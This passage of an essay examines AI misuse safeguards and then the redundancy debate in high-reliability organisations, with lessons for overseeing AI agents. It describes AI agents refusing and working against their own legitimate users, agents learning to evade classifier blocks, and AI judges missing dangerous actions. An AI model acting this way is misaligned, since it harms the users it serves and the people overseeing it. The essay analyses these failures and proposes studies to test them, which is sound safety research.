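This defence weakens with time, because it justifies a temporary ban only while the developer is working on a better replacement. The August update came about two months after launch, which fits the company's account, but it mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Researchers in virology and drug design still had to wait.

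### Verified access

Anthropic offers those researchers *verified access*, in which a developer checks who someone is and then loosens the safeguards for them. A hospital's security team and a gang of thieves may send the same request, so the developer needs proof of identity to tell them apart. Anthropic runs one such programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.

Access has been slow to arrive. On 9 June, Anthropic promised that some biomedical researchers could join "in the coming weeks". When it released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, it had enrolled its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of organisations in the United States. By November both programmes had recently expanded, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Access can also lag behind new models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in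 your conversation with Opus 5* notes that the cybersecurity programme does not yet include Opus 5.5, although that model has its own classifiers for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission.

People without a company or university to vouch for them may find it hard to qualify. Much security research comes from individuals, and students need to learn before they have credentials. Programmes that begin in one country also leave out defenders elsewhere, who face the same attackers.

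Checking how people use a model can also compromise their privacy. At launch, Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their requests and the answers for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests and find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because the retention would have exposed its secret questions. A hospital or law firm could object for a similar reason. In September, Anthropic let eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 without this retention, and announced a system in which customers store the data themselves and normally do any human review. That reduces the privacy problem, but the person misusing the model may be one of the customer's own employees.

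Even perfect verification can only confirm who someone is, without revealing what they intend. Lubitz was a licensed pilot who was authorized to be in the cockpit. A vetted scientist can turn malicious or have their account stolen. Compared with a general ban, verified access still shrinks the group of people who could misuse the model and makes each of them easier to trace.

### Moving to models without safeguards

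People blocked by a safeguard may switch to a different product, much as programmers annoyed by approval prompts turn them off. Bianco expects security teams to switch, and advises them to record how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready. He argues that attackers already have the advantage because they can choose an open model that rarely refuses, or remove the safety training from one. He cites state-sponsored groups that began running models on their own computers after developers banned them.

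That example partly supports the safeguards. If the banned groups now use weaker models, the ban has made their work harder. The benefit lasts only as long as the best restricted models stay ahead of the best open ones, and it varies by task. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open model, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in the Amazon report. For that task, a safeguard on Fable 5 would block defenders who follow the rules, while attackers would switch to an equally good tool.

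The suspension of Fable 5 in June led to the same complaint on a larger scale. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 security leaders sent the US government a letter asking it to reverse its order, arguing that the order weakened defenders while GLM-5.2 took Fable 5's place. They objected to losing the whole model, not to its classifiers, so the letter is not evidence that the classifiers did more harm than good.

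Better evidence would show how many defenders and attackers switch models after a refusal, and how much worse each group then performs. Developers could estimate part of this by giving looser safeguards to a random subset of verified security teams and comparing how quickly they and the other teams fix vulnerabilities.

### Could misuse safeguards make models misbehave?

In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (2026), Simeon Campos suggests a more serious problem, that safeguards against misuse cause *misaligned* behaviour, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people it works for. Developers train models to resist long and clever attempts to extract forbidden help. Campos thinks this makes models too suspicious of anything near a forbidden subject, so they may resist or work against a legitimate user. He bases the idea on an incident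 in which AI agents refused to obey his co-founder, and on his impression that many recent incidents have involved cybersecurity.

This is a hypothesis, and neither observation tests it. Cybersecurity tasks may produce more incidents simply because they give an agent powerful tools and obstacles to get around. Campos proposes three studies:

1. Researchers would write a series of prompts running from close to cybersecurity to clearly unrelated, and measure misaligned behaviour at each step. He predicts a steep rise near the forbidden subject.
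2. Developers would estimate what share of recent serious cyberattacks used their models. If restricted models account for more than half, Campos would remove the cybersecurity safeguards trained into them.
3. Researchers would compare models that have more or less safety training, each with filters ranging from none to very strict, to find out which kind of safeguard causes the problem.

The first study could not establish the cause by itself, because misbehavior could also rise on tasks near cybersecurity if those tasks offer more chances to misbehave. The second study addresses whether the safeguards are worth keeping, not whether they cause misalignment, and it leaves out the attacks they prevented.

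The third is the most informative because it would change the safeguards while keeping the tasks the same. It would also help distinguish between two remedies. If safety training is the cause, developers could rely more on external classifiers, which leave the model unchanged. Campos suspects that classifiers may cause trouble too, because a block can end an agent's task, and the agent may learn to avoid being blocked. Fable and Mythos offer a partial test, since they are the same model behind different classifiers. If Campos is right, Fable should misbehave more than Mythos on identical tasks, especially those close to cybersecurity. This comparison would also test Anthropic's expectation that the two are about equally well aligned because they share a model.

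Campos's current best guess is that developers should remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including the classifiers, and help companies strengthen their defences. For biology, he would keep the classifiers and remove only the safeguards trained into the model. Treating biology more cautiously is reasonable even if his hypothesis is wrong, because a company can patch its software after an attack, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread.

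## Whether well-run organisations can make redundancy work

Some organisations do dangerous work with many overlapping safety layers and rarely have a serious accident. Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about whether good management explains their low accident rates, and whether the same methods would work in a nuclear plant or a missile-warning centre.

### Perrow's argument that some accidents are normal

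The sociologist Charles Perrow took the pessimistic side after studying Three Mile Island. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his summary of that accident: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) makes a general argument:

1. Every part of a large system, including its staff, sometimes fails.
2. Some systems are *interactively complex*. Their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly see or understand.
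3. Some systems are *tightly coupled*. A change in one part rapidly affects others, which leaves little time to step in.
4. In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine in an unforeseen way, and the damage will spread before operators understand it.
5. Management cannot solve this, because the two properties need opposite remedies. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, whereas tight coupling requires fixed responses that everyone has practised.
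6. Redundancy cannot solve it either. Each backup adds parts and connections, and can hide a fault by covering for it.

Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are "normal", meaning that they follow from the design, even if they are rare. He sorted industries by the two properties:

| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Most manufacturing | Dams |
| Complex interactions | Universities, research firms | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, aircraft, space missions |

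Downer gives an invented example of how backups can add danger even when they fail independently. An aircraft can fly on one engine, but each engine fails on 1 flight in 10, and 1 failure in 10 is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of losing the aircraft on a flight is 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. The extra engines make a total loss of power very unlikely, but they double the number of engines that can explode. Boeing made the same kind of argument, with far smaller probabilities, for giving its 777 two engines.

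### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

In 1984 Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did hazardous work with few accidents, which became known as *high-reliability organisations*. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on two US Navy carriers. Many of the crew were about 20 years old, and almost the whole crew was replaced about every 40 months.

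An aircraft landing on a carrier catches a cable on the deck, and four machines below, called arresting-gear engines, control how hard the cables pull. Crews set these engines for each aircraft's weight. A setting that is too heavy can tear off the aircraft's hook, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams in different compartments set the four engines by hand, two other stations repeat the settings, and up to a dozen people may be listening. Experienced listeners pay little attention to the routine chatter but react almost at once to anything out of place.

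By April 1987 aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the carrier *Enterprise*, which required about a million settings. The ship had no record of a setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Veterans thought six or seven serious errors had occurred across the whole fleet in 20 years. Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate at about one in a million settings.

These figures do not show how much the cross-checks contributed, because the Navy kept no record of wrong settings that were corrected in time. The checks caught about 99.9% of the errors if the teams got 1 setting in 1,000 wrong, but only about 90% if they got 1 in 100,000 wrong.

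An aircraft carrier has little room for spare people, so most of its human backups have other jobs. Most officers know several tasks besides their own and could take them over in an emergency. Some units normally work below capacity so that they can absorb the work of a unit that fails. In the centre that directs combat, several people simply watch what others are doing. They follow the task as it happens and know enough about it to notice a mistake, unlike a second nurse who has just heard the expected dose.

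Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck also has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations if something looks dangerous, without asking a superior, and faces no penalty for being wrong. In one well-known story, a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne aircraft to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation the next day.

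Some of the carriers' redundancy added risk. The spare aircraft they carried to replace any they lost crowded the deck and made it more dangerous to move planes around. Crews also needed constant practice. When the Navy cut one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw the risks rise.

La Porte and Consolini (1991) set out the wider case using the carriers, air traffic control and the management of an electricity grid. They reported that leaders in these organisations gave high priority to both safety and performance, and that staff agreed on those goals. Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and a colleague later reduced the findings to five principles:

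- *Preoccupation with failure:* staff treat a small error or near miss as a sign that something larger may be wrong, and report it.
- *Reluctance to simplify:* they look for more than one explanation of an odd reading.
- *Sensitivity to operations:* they keep track of what is happening now across the whole task.
- *Commitment to resilience:* they practise recovering from errors that get through.
- *Deference to expertise:* in a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank.

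These principles could counter several of the ways redundancy fails. When staff report a corrected error, the organisation learns that one layer has weakened before the others fail too. A checker who knows the whole task is also less likely to repeat a colleague's mistake.

The evidence that the principles cause safety is weaker. Researchers chose organisations with good records and described their practices, but didn't check whether organisations with bad records did the same things. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but the angled decks and better landing lights it adopted over that period also contributed to the fall. Even so, Dulac and colleagues write that landing on a carrier has a high accident rate compared with many other risky activities.

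The original studies also covered only parts of organisations. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that flight operations are just one of a carrier's tasks, along with navigation, weapons handling and supply. The *Enterprise*, which had a good landing record, ran aground off San Diego during the research. Rochlin and colleagues thought this might have been partly due to combining two exercises that were usually held separately.

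### Sagan's test and the crash at Thule

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. This should have been a favourable case for the high-reliability view, since the military had money, discipline and constant training, and no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. Sagan looked for near misses. If Perrow was right, there should have been many, including some caused by safety measures.

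On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon.

Another case involved a backup to the radar station at Thule, in Greenland, which watched for Soviet missiles. If commanders lost contact with Thule, they could not tell whether it had been attacked or a communication line had broken. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers, therefore kept a B-52 circling above the base to report whether the base was still there. The aircraft also carried four hydrogen bombs, because it was part of the force SAC kept in the air ready to attack.

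On 21 January 1968:

1. A crew member had stowed foam cushions under a seat, near a heating vent.
2. The cabin was cold, so the crew drew extra hot air from the engines, and the cushions caught fire.
3. Smoke filled the cockpit, the electrical power failed and the crew bailed out. Six of the seven survived.
4. The bomber crashed on sea ice about seven miles from the base. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

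Sagan considered what might have happened if the aircraft had hit the radar station and a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion. Commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, while separate sensors detected the explosion at Thule. A single crash would have caused three signals that seemed independent and all pointed to a Soviet attack.

Much more would have had to go wrong for this to happen, because designers had made an accidental nuclear explosion very unlikely. But the risk was unnecessary, since an aircraft without bombs could have watched the base just as well. The United States stopped its routine airborne alert flights with nuclear weapons soon afterwards.

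### The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

By 1979, American satellites detected the heat of a missile launch and radars on the ground tracked the missile. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this use of two physical effects a critical cross-check. The information went to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, to SAC's headquarters in Nebraska, and to command centres at the Pentagon and in Maryland.

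If the data were unclear, duty officers held a *missile display conference*. They could move up to a *threat assessment conference*, which brought in more senior people, and then to a *missile attack conference*, which included the president. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held four threat assessment conferences and 147 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America. They had never held a missile attack conference.

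On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers indicated a large Soviet attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape, and that the system sent its contents to the other command centres. Fighters took off before officers established that the warning was false. The radar sites reported no missiles when the warning centre contacted them. Some officers had doubted the warning from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm.

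The next year brought three false warnings in ten days. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. According to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, and the senators' report, the second unfolded on 3 June as follows:

- At about 2:26 am, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any.
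- Within two minutes, SAC ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen then cleared.
- Six minutes after the first warning, the screen showed 2,020 missiles launched from land.
- Twelve minutes after it, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles. Later it showed 220, all of which had supposedly already landed.
- The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference also triggered preparations for war, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.
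- After 32 minutes the conference ended, and a minute later SAC ended its alert.

On 6 June, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. They reproduced it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. A program change made after the first alert should have caught the error but did not.

The cause was one faulty chip in a machine that prepared NORAD's messages. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending. The false warnings therefore came from the line test, a safety layer meant to ensure that a real warning would get through.

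Officers recognised the error because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different centres had received different numbers. Redundancy worked here because data from the satellites and some of the radars reached every centre directly, without passing through the faulty machine. A second copy of NORAD's message would have been much less useful.

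Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not come close to starting a nuclear war, because officers would have had to take many more steps to launch an attack. But precautions can themselves be dangerous. Soviet observers who saw American bombers and command aircraft preparing for war might have begun their own preparations, which American sensors would then have detected. The senators also asked whether the centres could have handled a real attack that began during the confusion. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, wanted to be sure that repeated false alarms would not lead people to ignore a real one.

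Some of the best remedies removed a hazard instead of adding a layer. NORAD changed the line test so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and opened a site for testing software away from the live system. It also added a screen showing what it was sending. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. This makes false alerts rarer, but could delay the alert in a real attack if the warning and the data disagreed.

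The military's record of learning was mixed. A test tape contributed to a false warning in 1962, and a training tape caused another in November 1979. The Air Force had accepted NORAD's new computer system two months earlier, even though GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, had warned of serious problems with the computers. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reports that false events continued despite repairs and additional redundant systems.

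Sagan judged that this history fitted Perrow's theory better. It contains good evidence that safety measures created new dangers and that a disciplined organisation repeated its mistakes. But people and independent sensors also stopped every false warning before it did irreversible harm, as the high-reliability researchers would expect.

### Reliability and safety are different

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both sides for treating accidents mainly as the result of failed parts. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, whereas a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable loss. A system can cause such a loss even when every part is reliable.

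NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander spacecraft in 1999. Investigators believed that its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded during the descent, and that the software took this to mean the craft had landed, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. Engineers knew that the signal was normal. A second computer running the same software would probably have made the same mistake.

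A system can be safe but unreliable. A chemical plant that never runs will not poison anyone, but it produces no chemicals. Organisations often have to give up some output for safety, for instance by landing aircraft only in good weather, so even if they tell everyone to do their job reliably, they still have to decide how much risk to accept.

Leveson and colleagues accept Perrow's point that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, but object that he attributes them to whole industries, when engineers can choose a looser design. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Redundancy is only one tool among many. It works best against random failures of individual parts, and can add complexity without protecting against design errors.

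The high-reliability argument is also weaker if air traffic control and peacetime carriers are loosely coupled, because their success then does not show that good management can make a tightly coupled system safe. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that these organisations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". These organisations could also put safety first more easily, since a carrier on a training voyage can cancel flights in bad weather. A company with customers waiting, or the same ship in a war, has stronger reasons to keep operating.

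Moving authority down the ranks also has limits. A sailor who stops a landing sends the aircraft back into nearly empty sky, which is almost always safe. A pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly towards an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and some pilots have come close to collisions this way. Front-line staff can safely make such decisions alone only if the designers have made stopping safe or if staff can see what is happening elsewhere.

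### Why testing cannot prove that backups are independent

Even an excellent organisation cannot test whether its backups are independent enough for the most demanding work. At the reliability airliners require, testing two devices as a pair would take impossibly long, so engineers multiply the devices' separate failure rates instead. That calculation assumes the devices fail independently, and Downer explains that engineers can measure how often they fail together only by testing them as a pair.

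Engineers respond by making the devices different, but they have to decide which differences matter. Two engines by different makers may both have been designed to survive a 4-pound bird, and a 20-pound swan could disable either. Using devices that measure different things, such as temperature and pressure, is better. But extreme temperatures and pressures often occur together, and strong shaking could break both devices.

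Downer argues that, in practice, aviation regulators rely much more on experience than on these calculations. They have long records of earlier aircraft and require new designs to resemble those aircraft closely, which works only where technology changes slowly. When a design differs substantially from earlier ones, regulators have to rely more on calculations that assume a degree of independence nobody has measured.

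### Could either theory be proved wrong?

As usually stated, both theories can explain almost any safety record. Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable but perhaps rare, so 50 years without one does not refute his theory. After an accident, high-reliability researchers can say that the organisation was not highly reliable after all. Perrow admitted that his own scheme had a similar problem, because he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly by its number of accidents.

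Neither theory predicts how often disasters should happen. Such predictions would help researchers test the theories against each other, given records from enough plants. Suppose one theory predicted a disaster once in 1,000 years at each plant of a certain kind, and the other once in 10,000. Fifty years without a disaster at a single plant would be 95% likely under the first theory and 99.5% likely under the second, so it would give researchers almost no reason to prefer either theory. Fifty years without a disaster at any of 100 such plants would be less than 1% likely under the first and about 61% likely under the second.

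Researchers could still test these theories on smaller events by comparing near misses at plants with similar hazards. They could rate each plant's coupling and complexity from its design, without seeing the accident records, and separately rate how well it follows the five principles. If Perrow is right, good management should help much less at complex, tightly coupled plants, and many near misses there should involve combinations of faults that no safety study had listed. Plants that report near misses more honestly would look worse, so inspectors would need to count some events themselves.

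The two theories lead to different advice. Perrow's implies that society should give up some technologies, or at least make them simpler and less tightly coupled. The high-reliability view favours spending on training, spare capacity and reporting. A manager can follow both sets of advice, and *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) proposes a system for learning from small incidents as a bridge between the two theories.

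### What AI developers and operators have and lack

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in 2018 that an AI system used in high-risk settings and the people around it must function together as a high-reliability organisation. Developers and operators meet some of the conditions for this much better than others.

Permission checks on coding agents get plenty of practice because an agent asks for approval all day, whereas a reactor's emergency systems may go years without being needed. Developers can also repeat a test thousands of times, or plant a dangerous command among real ones to see whether it is caught. These tests reveal common errors quickly but are less informative about rare failures or attackers who adapt.

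AI developers understand their models much less well than a carrier's crew understands its ship. Nobody can list in advance the requests that will make a model misbehave, and Yang could explain only part of why AI judges missed the same dangerous actions. The models also change quickly. A carrier stays largely the same as its crew changes, but Anthropic replaced Fable 5 twice within about five months of its release. Experience with one version may not apply to the next, so developers have little of the long service history that aviation regulators rely on.

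People who supervise AI agents can stop the work, as sailors on an aircraft carrier can. In Anthropic's experiment, any tester could block a dangerous command with a click, but most testers approved it. They lacked the knowledge of the whole task that makes cross-checks work on a carrier. Adding AI judges is a weak substitute because the judges often miss the same problems. Stopping an agent is also less safe than stopping work on a carrier, since it can leave the agent's task half done.

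Near-miss reporting is still limited, and the public reports that Zhong and colleagues had to rely on seldom describe dangers that someone caught in time. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976, run by NASA rather than by the regulator, which can punish pilots. AI developers could support something similar, but they compete and may not want to reveal weaknesses that attackers could use. An independent body could receive the details privately and publish only the patterns.

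Safety also competes with speed. Many users bypass permission checks to save time, and developers lose customers if their safeguards block too much. Few AI companies can cancel a day's work as easily as an aircraft carrier on a training voyage can.

Loosening the coupling is more within their control. An operator can hold back an agent's file changes until somebody accepts them, and can delay payments by an hour. These measures give people time to notice a mistake, even one nobody predicted. They suit routine office work better than stopping a cyberattack, where an hour's delay could let the attacker finish.
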